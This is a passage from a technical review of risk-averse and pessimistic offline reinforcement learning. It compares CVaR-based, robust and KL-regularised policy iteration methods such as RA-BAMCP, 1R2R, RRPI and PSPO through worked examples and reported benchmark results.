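| Always toss the fair coin | 5 | 2.3 | 0 |

A learner that considers only the worst models doesn't penalize the coin, because the coin's expected return is 5 in both models. The value in the last column is 1 because the belief is frozen, so even after a first reward of 1, the calculation values the nine later risky steps at 0.

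### Guarding against the worst models

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the observation that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because the designer estimated the model from data. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return y:

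maximise y subject to Pr_b[J(π,T) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.1, the policy's expected return is at least y with posterior probability 0.9, where y is the value at risk of J(π,T) over the belief. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that Delage and Mannor's problem is NP-hard in general, even if the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

A percentile says nothing about how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose a policy earns 10 in 96 per cent of the models and −1,000 in the rest. At ε = 0.05 the percentile criterion values it at 10, whereas its CVaR at 0.05 is about −798. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection, and add that the criterion also ignores the mean. They propose the soft-robust objective

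(1 − λ) E_b[J(π,T)] + λ CVaR_α[J(π,T)],

with λ between 0 and 1. In dual form, the adversary can multiply a model's weight by any factor from 1 − λ to 1 − λ + λ/α. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the factor lies between 0.5 and 10.5, so no model drops out altogether. In the example, a soft-robust learner with α = 0.1 tries the risky action if λ is below about 0.74.

The soft-robust problem is NP-hard too, even without CVaR (λ = 0), when the learner only has to find the memoryless policy that does best on average over several models. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik give an exact algorithm for small problems and approximate larger ones with a robust MDP.

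They also prove a result about the optimiser's curse, the selection effect behind model exploitation. Suppose the true model is drawn from the prior, and the learner keeps one model per episode and finds the exact optimum. On average, the true return then equals the predicted return if λ = 0 and is at least as high for any other λ. In a test with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 recorded transitions, planning with the observed frequencies produced returns well below the predictions. Planning in the mean transition model reduced this gap only slightly, while keeping one model per episode removed it. Part of the overoptimism that pessimistic methods correct therefore comes from redrawing the model rather than from a lack of caution.

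Many methods approximate the percentile criterion with a robust MDP, whose fixed uncertainty set can add excess caution. Lobo, Zick and colleagues show how much in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their example, an action leads to one of three final states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with counts 10, 10 and 1. At ε = 0.2, the worst model in the uncertainty set gives an expected reward of 0.025. They report 0.17 for the percentile itself, and an exact calculation gives about 0.15.

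The set is too large because it has to cover the most probable models in every direction, including directions that don't affect the return. It also grows with the number of states. Their alternative applies the value at risk at each state, using posterior samples, and needs no explicit set. It still gives only a lower bound on the percentile criterion, but the bound is tighter.

### Guarding against the worst episodes

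An episode can go badly because the model is unfavourable or because of bad luck in a good model. A taxi may be late because the roads are busier than expected that day, or because it hits every red light. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses this example to argue for maximising the CVaR of the total return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which covers both causes.

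For a fixed policy, the dual form of CVaR can be interpreted as an adversary that makes unfavourable models more likely, unfavourable transitions within each model more likely, or both. The adversary multiplies each probability by a factor, and the product of these factors may not exceed 1/α for any model and history.

Rigter and colleagues turn this into a game between the agent and the adversary. The state consists of the physical state, the history and a number y, which starts at α and tracks how much of the adversary's budget is left. Each round has three steps:

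1. The agent chooses an action and receives the reward.
2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s' by a factor ξ(s') between 0 and 1/y, such that the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. The game draws s' from the new probabilities, updates the belief and replaces y with yξ(s').

At α = 0.8, the adversary multiplies the probability that the first risky reward is 0 by 1.25, as before. If that reward is 0, then y = 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the adversary has no budget left. If it is 1, then y = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

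RA-BAMCP solves the game approximately with a tree search like BAMCP's, except that the adversary also makes choices, favouring factors with low or uncertain values. The adversary has a continuum of options, so the search adds them by progressive widening, as BA-MCTS does. It picks each new option by Bayesian optimisation, fitting a Gaussian process to the values found so far and using it to choose a promising candidate for the minimum. Root sampling doesn't work, because the adversary's limits depend on the belief-averaged probabilities, so the search has to compute the posterior at each new node.

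RA-BAMCP was tested on two small problems, with 2,000 episodes per method and a new model drawn from the prior for each episode. In one, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The prior for the chance of winning is Beta(10/11, 1/11), which has a mean of 0.91. At α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP almost never bet, and its final money had a CVaR of 9.98. A planner that optimised CVaR in the mean transition model had a CVaR of 0.

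Redrawing the model explains the failure. Six losses in a row have a probability of 1 in 1.8 million in the mean model but 1.9 per cent under the prior, because an agent that has lost once is probably playing an unfavourable game.

The other problem was a car journey over four types of road with unknown travel times. The table shows the results for three of the methods.

| Method | Level optimised | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Mean return |
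|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 1 (the mean) | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| RA-BAMCP | 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| RA-BAMCP | 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Planner in the mean model | 0.2 | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Planner in the mean model | 0.03 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 30.1 |

Protecting against bad outcomes at α = 0.03 reduced the agent's mean return by about 40 per cent. The planner that used the mean model did badly at α = 0.2, but when Rigter and colleagues lowered α to 0.03, the planner came close to RA-BAMCP's result for the worst fifth. Setting α lower can thus partly make up for the hidden risk, although a designer would have to know how much lower to set it.

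A policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters through trials in simulation, scored slightly higher than RA-BAMCP on the car journey at the 0.03 level (23.9) but clearly lower at the 0.2 level (24.7). It took about ten hours to train, while RA-BAMCP needed three to four minutes of search per episode.

### Time inconsistency

The number y is there because static CVaR is time-inconsistent. A plan that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through if the agent applies the same measure again. For example, an agent first receives a bonus of either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and then chooses between a certain 4 and an equal chance of 10 or 0.

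At α = 0.5, CVaR averages the worst half of the outcomes, which here are those without the bonus. Gambling averages 5 in that half, compared with a certain 4, so the best initial plan is to gamble after missing the bonus. But if the agent recalculates CVaR at that point, it counts only the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, which pay 0, so it abandons the plan and takes the certain 4.

An agent can keep following its original plan by adjusting its CVaR level, y. Missing the bonus uses up the adversary's budget, so y rises from 0.5 to 1 and the agent should now maximise the mean. If the agent gets the bonus, y falls to 0 because the outcomes that follow don't affect the CVaR. The right action therefore depends on the history, even in an MDP with known dynamics.

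Nested risk avoids the inconsistency by using the same level at every step. Its agent plans to take the certain 4 and still takes it when the time comes, but the CVaR of the total is 4 instead of 5. Its adversary also gets a new budget at every step, so over H steps it can multiply the probability of a history by up to (1/α)^H. At α = 0.1 and ten steps, that limit is ten billion, compared with ten for static risk.

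### A decomposition that overstates the return

Dynamic programming over pairs (s,y) should find the best policy if y contains everything the agent needs to remember. Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic programming equation over these pairs in 2015, and many later methods adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the equation can give a wrong answer, however finely the learner divides up the values of y.

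The counterexample has one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With the certain reward, the worst half of the outcomes averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the rewards of 10, and averages −14, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

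The equation gives 4. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. The certain option is then worth 10 − 10ζ on average, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. If the agent always took the certain 0, the adversary would set ζ = 1 and the agent would get 0. But at ζ = 1 the adversary has no budget left to make the gamble worse, so the gamble is worth its mean of 40. In the equation, the agent chooses after seeing ζ, so it would switch to the gamble. The adversary therefore does best with ζ = 0.6, where both options are worth 4.

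The agent has no actual adversary to observe, so it must choose one action for state 1. The equation replaces "choose a policy, then find the worst reweighting" with "choose a reweighting, then find the best policy", which can raise the value but never lower it. For a fixed policy that doesn't depend on y, there is no policy choice to reorder, so the decomposition is correct.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to policies that depend on y. The equation's value for such a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also prove that some problems have no single policy over pairs (s,y) that is optimal for every starting level. In their example, the agent reaches the same state with y = 0.5 from starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but each starting level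 requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

Hau and colleagues list the 2021 method among the algorithms whose optimality their result refutes. An ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose prior puts all its weight on one model, so the counterexample applies here too. In Rigter and colleagues' game, the agent's policy may depend on y, which reveals what the adversary did. An agent that gambles when y is above 0.6 and otherwise takes the certain 0 guarantees itself 4 in the game, although no policy has a CVaR above 0. The claimed equality between the game and the original problem is therefore false, and a search that solved the game perfectly could still choose the wrong policy.

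The reported scores are still valid because Rigter and colleagues measured them by running the policies rather than using the values the search computed. But their claim that RA-BAMCP is near-optimal in the betting game rests partly on a comparison with a planner that uses the same equation, and that comparison can't confirm what the optimum is.

A different decomposition does work. CVaR can also be written as

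CVaR_α(Z) = max_z { z − E[max(z − Z, 0)]/α }.

For a fixed target z, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below z, which is an ordinary dynamic programme if the state includes the reward collected so far. A search over z then finds the best target. For the agent that tries the risky action once at α = 0.8, the best z is 10, and the formula again gives 10 − 2.3/0.8 = 7.125. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect such methods. The drawback is that the reward so far is continuous and has no natural limits, whereas y lies between 0 and 1.

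### Caution at every step: 1R2R

*One Risk to Rule Them All* applies nested risk to the offline problem, with the frozen posterior and fresh draws described earlier. Its algorithm, 1R2R, changes only how the learner generates simulated transitions:

1. Start from a state in D, and let the policy choose an action.
2. Draw m candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of each candidate, and shift probability towards the low values.
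4. Draw the next state from the new probabilities and store the transition.
5. Repeat for a short rollout, then train the policy and the critic with SAC on recorded and simulated transitions.

With CVaR at α = 0.2 and m = 10, the two candidate next states with the lowest values each get probability 1/2 and the rest get none. PhyB also selects low values, but it ranks models by the average value of the next states they predict. 1R2R ranks the next states themselves, so it also penalises noise that all the models predict.

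The two kinds of uncertainty combine in a simple way if everything is normal. Suppose the networks' predicted means vary with standard deviation σ_E, each network predicts noise with standard deviation σ_A, and the value of the next state changes linearly with slope K. The variance of the next state's value is then K²(σ_E² + σ_A²), and its CVaR lies below its mean by

c(α) |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²), where c(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

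Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its quantile function. The factor c(α) is 0.80 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth.

With σ_E = 0.4, σ_A = 0.3, K = 1 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.88. Swapping the two standard deviations doesn't change it, so the policy is penalized equally for uncertainty about the dynamics and for randomness in them. *One Risk to Rule Them All* presents this as a simplification, since a bad outcome is bad whichever of the two caused it.

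But because the variances are added, disagreement between the models raises the penalty less when the environment is noisy. Without noise, a disagreement of σ_E = 0.2 raises the penalty by 0.35. If σ_A is 1, the same disagreement raises it by only 0.035. The penalty then does little to steer the policy away from unfamiliar actions and toward familiar ones that are equally noisy, although the models may be wrong about the unfamiliar ones. The paper suggests future work on measures that weight the two sources of uncertainty separately.

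### What the 1R2R experiments show

On the standard D4RL robot tasks, which have no noise, 1R2R was competitive with the strongest risk-neutral methods. Without the reweighting in step 3, training diverged on at least three of the 12 datasets. Being cautious where the models disagree can therefore keep a policy near the data without a separate penalty.

Two noisy problems tested whether 1R2R also limits losses from chance. In one, the agent must exchange currency at a fluctuating rate before a deadline. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effects vary. The scores are static CVaR at 0.1, with the mean in brackets.

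| Version | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 (78.8) | 53.9 (73.5) |
| Without reweighting | 31.4 (99.7) | 41.2 (56.7) |
| With a single model | 61.3 (80.1) | 47.3 (64.3) |
| RAMBO | 28.7 (99.6) | 52.5 (73.3) |

In currency exchange, the reweighting doubled the CVaR and lowered the mean by a fifth. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so most of the benefit came from pessimism about random outcomes. In HIV treatment, RAMBO, which is pessimistic about the model but not about random outcomes, matched 1R2R on both the mean and the CVaR. The two versions of 1R2R with parts removed also varied a lot between runs, so the evidence that either part helps is weaker there.

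The last test added random pushes to two of the D4RL robots, hopper and walker2d, at two strengths. The results below are the reported static CVaR scores at 0.1, averaged over robots and strengths. TD3+BC uses no dynamics model and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Dataset | 1R2R with CVaR | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
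| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

The paper describes 1R2R as the best method on the medium and medium-replay datasets, but these averages support that only for medium-replay. CQL and TD3+BC, which aren't designed to limit risk, protected the robots better on the medium and medium-expert datasets. The paper cites earlier findings that model-based methods do less well on medium-expert data, which mixes two behaviour policies.

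None of these scores measures the nested risk that 1R2R optimises. Nested risk has no obvious meaning as a forecast, so the 1R2R paper evaluated the policy by static CVaR and tuned the algorithm's risk level and rollout length in the true environment. The paper gives two reasons for choosing nested risk. It discourages the policy from leaving the data at any single step, and it works with short rollouts, whereas static risk would require simulating whole episodes, in which model errors build up. NEUBAY has since used rollouts of hundreds of steps, which weakens the second reason.

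### How the caution fades with data

1R2R's penalty never disappears in a noisy environment, because σ_A stays the same however much data there is. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study a nested measure without this property. At each step, they average over the next states within each model, then take the CVaR over the models. Their measure assigns the known fair coin its full value of 5 and the untried risky action a value of 0.

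They prove how far this measure understates the true value of a policy when the states are finite and the belief is a Dirichlet distribution. Take a state–action pair with n recorded transitions, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true value of the next state. For large n, the average shortfall from one step is about

γ c(α) σ/√n,

with the same factor c(α) as in the normal case above. Four times as much data therefore halves it. The shortfalls of later steps add up, with discounting. If every pair the policy uses has σ = 1 and n = 100, the total at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 is about 17. With n = 400 it is about 9.

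These are averages over possible datasets. The posterior mean varies around the truth with a standard deviation of about σ/√n, and some datasets can push it high enough that CVaR still overestimates the value. For a single uncertain step, this happens in about 4 per cent of datasets at α = 0.1 and about 21 per cent at α = 0.5.

The theorem also assumes that the number of transitions from each state-action pair the policy uses grows in proportion to the dataset. This holds if the policy collects the data. It fails for an action missing from D, so the shortfall for that action never shrinks. In an offline problem, the measure therefore becomes nearly neutral about actions that are common in D but stays pessimistic about untried ones.

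Wang and Zhou use CVaR online. Before each episode, their agent draws about 1/α models from the posterior and plans against the least favourable ones at each step. It then acts for ten steps and updates the posterior. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a 16-square grid where the agent slips sideways half the time and can get stuck in holes. With α set to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent had lower regret than Thompson sampling.

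The best CVaR level depended on how easily the agent could climb out of a hole. Of the four levels tested, the best was 0.01 when the agent had a 10 per cent chance per step of climbing out, 0.1 at 20 per cent, and 0.2 at 60 and 80 per cent. If holes are easy to leave, falling into one does little harm and shows the agent that a shorter route is safe.

The amount of data also mattered. In a bandit problem with ten actions, the agent with α = 0.1 had the lowest total regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. Its caution prevented serious mistakes early on, but the agent later kept avoiding actions it had learned too little about.

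## What does regularised policy iteration add?

Regularised policy iteration penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy, whereas CVaR changes how the learner values a policy. Lin and colleagues list both among the ways that Bayesian methods introduce pessimism. But whether the penalty makes a policy cautious depends on the reference policy, and the term "regularised policy iteration" covers methods with very different effects.

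### The improvement step

Ordinary policy iteration computes the Q-function of the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest Q-value. If two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 1.01, the policy switches completely, even if the difference is only an error in the critic. The regularised version chooses the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − η KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)),

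where π_ref is the reference policy and η the strength of the penalty. To solve this, let Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) and define

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s).

Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = η log Z(s) + η log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. Put this into the objective, and π_ref cancels:

η log Z(s) − η KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)).

The KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy and the state's value is V(s) = η log Z(s), a log-average of exponentials. The same argument gave the generalised posterior, with the prior in place of the reference policy and a loss in place of −Q.

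Suppose the reference policy takes a familiar action with probability 0.9 and a new action with probability 0.1, and their Q-values are 1 and 2. With η = 1, the weights are 0.9e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1e² = 0.74, so the new action gets probability 0.74/3.19 = 0.23. The value is log 3.19 = 1.16, which is the average Q-value of 1.23 minus a penalty of 0.07.

| η | Probability of the new action | Value of the state |
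|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.55 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

An action that the reference policy never takes keeps zero probability, however high its Q-value. Like PhyB's λ, η has the same units as the return, so it must scale with the rewards.

The log-average also replaces the ordinary state value in the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_i w_i Σ_s' T_i(s'|s,a) η log Σ_a' π_ref(a'|s') exp(Q(s',a')/η).

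The critic takes future penalties into account. If each Q-value changes by at most some amount, each log-average changes by at most the same amount. With fixed weights w_i, applying the equation repeatedly therefore converges, as it does without the penalty.

### One optimisation problem behind many algorithms

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive this equation from a single optimisation problem. Let d(s,a) be the share of its time that an agent spends taking action a in state s. The average reward is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in d. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Both constraints are linear too, so finding the best policy is a linear programme. From its objective, Neu and colleagues subtract

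η Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

the KL penalty averaged over the states that the agent visits. They prove that this term is convex in d, which isn't obvious because π also depends on d. The problem therefore has no misleading local optima. Each balance constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers are state values that satisfy the log-average equation. The derivation uses average reward, but its conclusions also hold for discounted returns.

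Algorithms differ in what they change between iterations. Mirror descent always uses the previous policy as the reference, while dual averaging keeps the form of the penalty fixed and gradually reduces η. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2015, approximates mirror descent. Neu and colleagues show that the exact form of TRPO converges to the optimal policy. TRPO's inventors had claimed only steady improvement, which can stall at a worse policy.

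Another experiment used a grid world where the agent learned the transition model as it acted. Rewards of 5, 50 and 200 lay at increasing distances from the start. With a fixed uniform reference and a fixed η, the agent never found the optimal policy. The other algorithms sometimes found it at intermediate penalty strengths. With a very weak penalty they got no further than the reward of 50, and with a very strong one they didn't get that far.

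A fixed reference also limits the final policy when the model is known. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how well the regularised problem approximates the unregularised one. A simple bound follows from the penalty. The best unregularised policy would incur a penalty of at most η log(1/p) per step, where p is the lowest probability that the reference gives to any action this policy uses. The regularised optimum's reward per step is therefore at most this much lower than that policy's. In the example with η = 1, the bound is 2.3 and the actual loss is 2 − 1.23 = 0.77.

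None of this explains why a penalty should help when the model is wrong, and Neu and colleagues say their work gives no statistical justification for it.

### Three devices with one name

To see what each device does offline, suppose there are two equally likely models. The new action is worth 4 under one and 0 under the other, so its average value is still 2. The familiar action is worth 1 under both.

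A penalty towards the behaviour policy, which collected the data, keeps the new action's probability at 0.23 however often the learner repeats the step. If the action is really worth 0, the policy earns 0.77 instead of the familiar action's 1. This is conservative, but the penalty measures how rarely the behaviour policy took an action, not how uncertain the action's consequences are. An action with probability 0.01 occurs about 100,000 times in ten million transitions, so the models may predict its consequences very well, but a policy that always takes it would still incur a penalty of 4.6η per step. In states that D doesn't contain, the behaviour policy's probabilities are themselves guesses.

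A penalty towards the previous policy limits the size of each step. With fixed Q-values and penalty strength η = 1, every step multiplies the odds of the new action by e. The odds start at 1 to 9, pass even after three steps and exceed 2,000 to 1 after ten. Taking k steps at strength η gives the same policy as taking one step from the starting policy at strength η/k, so the starting policy matters less and less. The strength therefore affects only how fast the policy reaches its endpoint. If the new action is really worth 0, the policy ends up earning nothing. Exact TRPO's convergence gives no protection offline, because it converges to the optimum of the learned model, which includes the model's errors.

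Taking the minimum over the models changes the Q-values themselves. The new action then gets a value of 0, so its probability falls whichever reference the learner uses.

| Reference policy | Value of the new action | Its probability after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | Average, 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Previous policy | Average, 2 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour policy | Minimum, 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
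| Previous policy | Minimum, 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

### Small steps in a pessimistic problem

Two algorithms combine a pessimistic choice of models with a penalty towards the previous policy. One is PhyB, which averages over the models with the lowest values. The other is Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI), by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*. RRPI first trains an ensemble on D by maximum likelihood, then repeats these steps:

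1. For each state–action pair in a batch of recorded and simulated transitions, compute the log-average value of the next state under every network, and use the lowest in the critic's target.
2. Move the policy towards π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η)/Z(s).
3. Move the reference policy some way towards the current policy.

With continuous actions, the log-average is an integral. RRPI estimates it by drawing actions from the current policy and weighting each by its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. With one draw, the estimate's expected value is the regularised value of the current policy, which is never above that of the best policy. More draws bring the expected value closer to the best policy's value.

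Lin, Fu and colleagues also cap the critic at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return if no reward exceeds 1, to prevent overestimation early in training. With γ = 0.99 the cap is 100, whereas an expert half-cheetah policy has a discounted return of roughly 1,200. Unless the rewards are rescaled, the cap would itself be a strong form of pessimism.

PhyB allows other distances than the KL divergence. A Bregman divergence takes a strictly convex function ψ and measures how far ψ(x) lies above the tangent to ψ at y:

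D_ψ(x,y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ∇ψ(y)·(x − y).

If ψ is the sum of x log x over the actions, this is the KL divergence. If ψ is half the squared length of x, this is half the squared distance, and the policy changes by addition instead of multiplication. In the example with η = 1, one step with the squared distance raises the new action's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, compared with 0.23 under the KL divergence.

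Lin, Wang and Zheng mix the two functions, with a weight of 0.9 on the KL part. Over three medium-quality datasets, the average score was about 89 with either function alone, 93 with a weight of 0.9 and 95 with equal weights. But a weight of 0.7 also gave about 89, so the benefit of mixing may be partly noise.

### Why the return cannot fall

PhyB and RRPI rely on the same short proof. Let J(π) be a policy's return in the method's pessimistic problem, and let Ĵ(π; π_k) be the same return minus the penalty for departing from π_k. If π_{k+1} maximises Ĵ(π; π_k), then

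J(π_{k+1}) ≥ Ĵ(π_{k+1}; π_k) ≥ Ĵ(π_k; π_k) = J(π_k).

The first inequality holds because the penalty is never negative, and the second because π_{k+1} is the maximiser. The equality holds because the penalty is zero when the policy does not change. The reference must be the previous policy, since the equality fails with any other. The argument covers only the return in the learned models, so the true return can fall while J rises.

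For PhyB, the proof needs an extra condition because the weights depend on the critic, so raising one model's value can lower the weighted average, as an earlier section showed. The proof rules this out by assuming that λ is at least as large as the biggest difference Δ between the models' values, although this assumption is missing from the theorem's statement. With λ = 0.33, the values from different half-cheetah models would have to agree to within about one part in 3,600. For the critic to converge with a fixed reference, the proof needs a much larger λ still, under the same condition as without the penalty.

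RRPI needs no such condition, because the minimum of several values never changes by more than the largest change among them. Its critic therefore converges for any fixed reference. Its main theorem proves not only steady improvement but also convergence to the best policy for the worst case. The policy converges because the ratio of two actions' probabilities grows without bound wherever one action's value stays above the other's in the limit. The starting policy must give every action some probability, since an action with zero probability can never gain any.

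However, the theorem defines the worst case as a single model that holds for the whole episode, while the algorithm picks the worst network separately for every state–action pair. The two agree only if the set of models contains every combination of these choices. This property is called rectangularity, and a set of ten separate networks lacks it. In the earlier example of the robot crossing two stretches of ground, the robot earns 1 in either model, but RRPI would value its policy at 0. Lin, Fu and colleagues warn that rectangular sets can be overly conservative.

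Their ablation tested the pessimism separately from the step limit by replacing the worst network with a random one and keeping the rest of the algorithm. Scores fell on all 18 D4RL datasets, by 1 to 72 per cent and typically by about 10 per cent. The spread between runs also grew on every dataset, up to 34-fold. Limiting the steps therefore didn't remove the need to guard against bad models. But the ablation doesn't show that the worst case is the right amount of caution, because it tested nothing between the worst network and a random one.

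### PSPO's two penalties

PSPO uses both reference policies. Its objective subtracts η KL(π‖π_ref) at every step, where π_ref is the fixed behaviour policy. Each update must also keep the average KL divergence from the previous policy below a limit ε, though in practice a penalty replaces this strict limit. In each iteration, the algorithm recomputes its model weights from the models' agreement with the critic, updates the critic with the log-average equation, then updates the policy.

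The theory covers these parts separately. If the belief is fixed, the log-average equation has a single solution, and its policy is optimal for the regularised objective. Under a further theorem, an update also raises the ordinary return, without the penalty, if the belief is fixed, the solution is exact, ε is sufficiently small and the regularised step points in a direction of rising return. The gain is then roughly proportional to √ε.

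The requirement about direction matters because the behaviour penalty can move the policy in the opposite direction. In the two-action example with η = 1, the regularised optimum takes the new action with probability 0.23. If the current policy takes it half the time, the update lowers this probability, and the model's estimate of the return falls from 1.5 towards 1.23. That would be sensible if the new action were overvalued. Lin and colleagues extend the result to neural policies, but only for small steps around the current parameters.

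### When the belief moves too

Updating the belief can undo a gain from the policy update. Lin and colleagues split the change over one full iteration into two parts. If b_k is the belief at iteration k and J_b(π) the return under belief b, then

J_{b_{k+1}}(π_{k+1}) − J_{b_k}(π_k) = [J_{b_k}(π_{k+1}) − J_{b_k}(π_k)] + [J_{b_{k+1}}(π_{k+1}) − J_{b_k}(π_{k+1})].

The first bracket is the gain from changing the policy under the old belief. The second is the effect of changing the belief while keeping the policy fixed, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose the policy update raises the new action's probability from 0.10 to 0.23, which raises the predicted return from 1.10 to 1.23. The critic then changes, and the weight of the model in which the action is worth 4 drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The action is now worth 1.2 on average, and the predicted return falls to 1.05, below the original 1.10.

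The true return doesn't depend on the belief, so its second bracket is zero. A fall in the predicted return may therefore correct an earlier overestimate, and a rise may introduce a new one. PhyB and RRPI have no separate belief step, because they choose or weight the models inside the Bellman equation. However, PhyB draws a new ensemble at each iteration, whereas its proof compares two policies under the same ensemble.

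PSPO's convergence theorem, whose condition appeared in an earlier section, covers the whole cycle. It assumes that the learner runs the critic and the belief to convergence for a fixed policy, then solves exactly for the best regularised policy. A stronger penalty (larger η) makes the condition easier to meet, since changing the critic by c changes the policy's action probabilities in any state by at most c/η in total. With η = 1, γ = 0.99 and Q-values of up to 100, allowing the policy to change makes the condition about 50 times as strict.

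The limit is a belief, a critic and a policy that are consistent with each other, but all three may be wrong about the environment. For neural networks, a corollary bounds the final distance from this limit if every update has a small error at every state and action. A low training loss on a batch doesn't guarantee this.

| | PhyB | RRPI | PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Previous | Previous | Behaviour, plus a limit on steps from the previous |
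| Models in the critic's target | Weighted average of the lowest | Lowest | Average weighted by agreement with the critic |
| Policy guarantee | Pessimistic return never falls, if λ is large enough | Worst-case return never falls and reaches its maximum | Small steps can improve the return under a fixed belief; full cycles converge under a strict condition |

All these guarantees assume exact solutions, but the algorithms take gradient steps with neural networks. PhyB and RRPI also use moving averages, which let the reference policy lag behind the previous policy. Returns that improve steadily may still level off below the best achievable return, as Lin and colleagues point out for PSPO. Lin, Wang and Zheng nevertheless conclude from steady improvement that PhyB reaches the optimal policy.

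### Is PSPO free of pessimism?

Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free", which is accurate in that PSPO doesn't penalise disagreement between the models or favour models with low values. But the behaviour penalty, which they introduce to stop the policy from taking too many actions outside the data, is also a form of caution.

The penalty can also be written as pessimism about values. For any policy, the penalised objective equals the worst result that an adversary can cause by lowering the value of each action a by an amount f(a), as long as the average of exp(f(a)/η) under the reference policy is at most 1. The adversary can lower an action's value more if the action is rarer in the data. In the example with η = 1, it can lower the value of the familiar action by at most 0.1 and that of the new action by up to 2.3.

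The evidence given for the label is the gap described earlier between predicted and true returns. This gap shows that the predictions weren't pessimistic, but the policy could still be pessimistic. If the new action is really worth 0, the learner with the behaviour penalty predicts a return of 1.23 and earns 0.77. It overestimates its return even though the penalty limits the new action to no more than a quarter of the time.

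The ablation without the behaviour policy as reference is more informative. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 4.7 to 78.6 per cent, and varied more between runs.

| Dataset type | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −13.3% | −68.1% | −13.9% |
| Medium | −5.8% | −13.2% | −9.1% |
| Medium-replay | −9.1% | −4.7% | −8.1% |
| Full-replay | −7.4% | −10.3% | −9.3% |
| Medium-expert | −17.3% | −12.8% | −8.3% |
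| Expert | −23.9% | −20.0% | −78.6% |

The losses on expert data were large for all three robots. Those datasets cover few actions besides good ones, so the models have little training data on other actions, and staying close to the behaviour policy sacrifices little performance. No loss exceeded about 10 per cent on the two replay types, which cover many more actions because they record a policy's whole course of training. This pattern would be expected if the penalty protects the policy where the data are narrow. The large loss for hopper on random data fits this explanation less well, since imitating a random policy is of little use in itself. There the penalty may help mainly by keeping the policy away from actions that the critic overvalues.

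## When does pessimism help, and when does averaging suffice?

PSPO's losses when its behaviour penalty is removed suggest that the right amount of caution depends on the dataset, but PSPO has too many interacting parts to test this cleanly. A bandit is a simpler test because it has no changing state, so prediction errors can't build up from step to step.

### A bandit with a hidden arm

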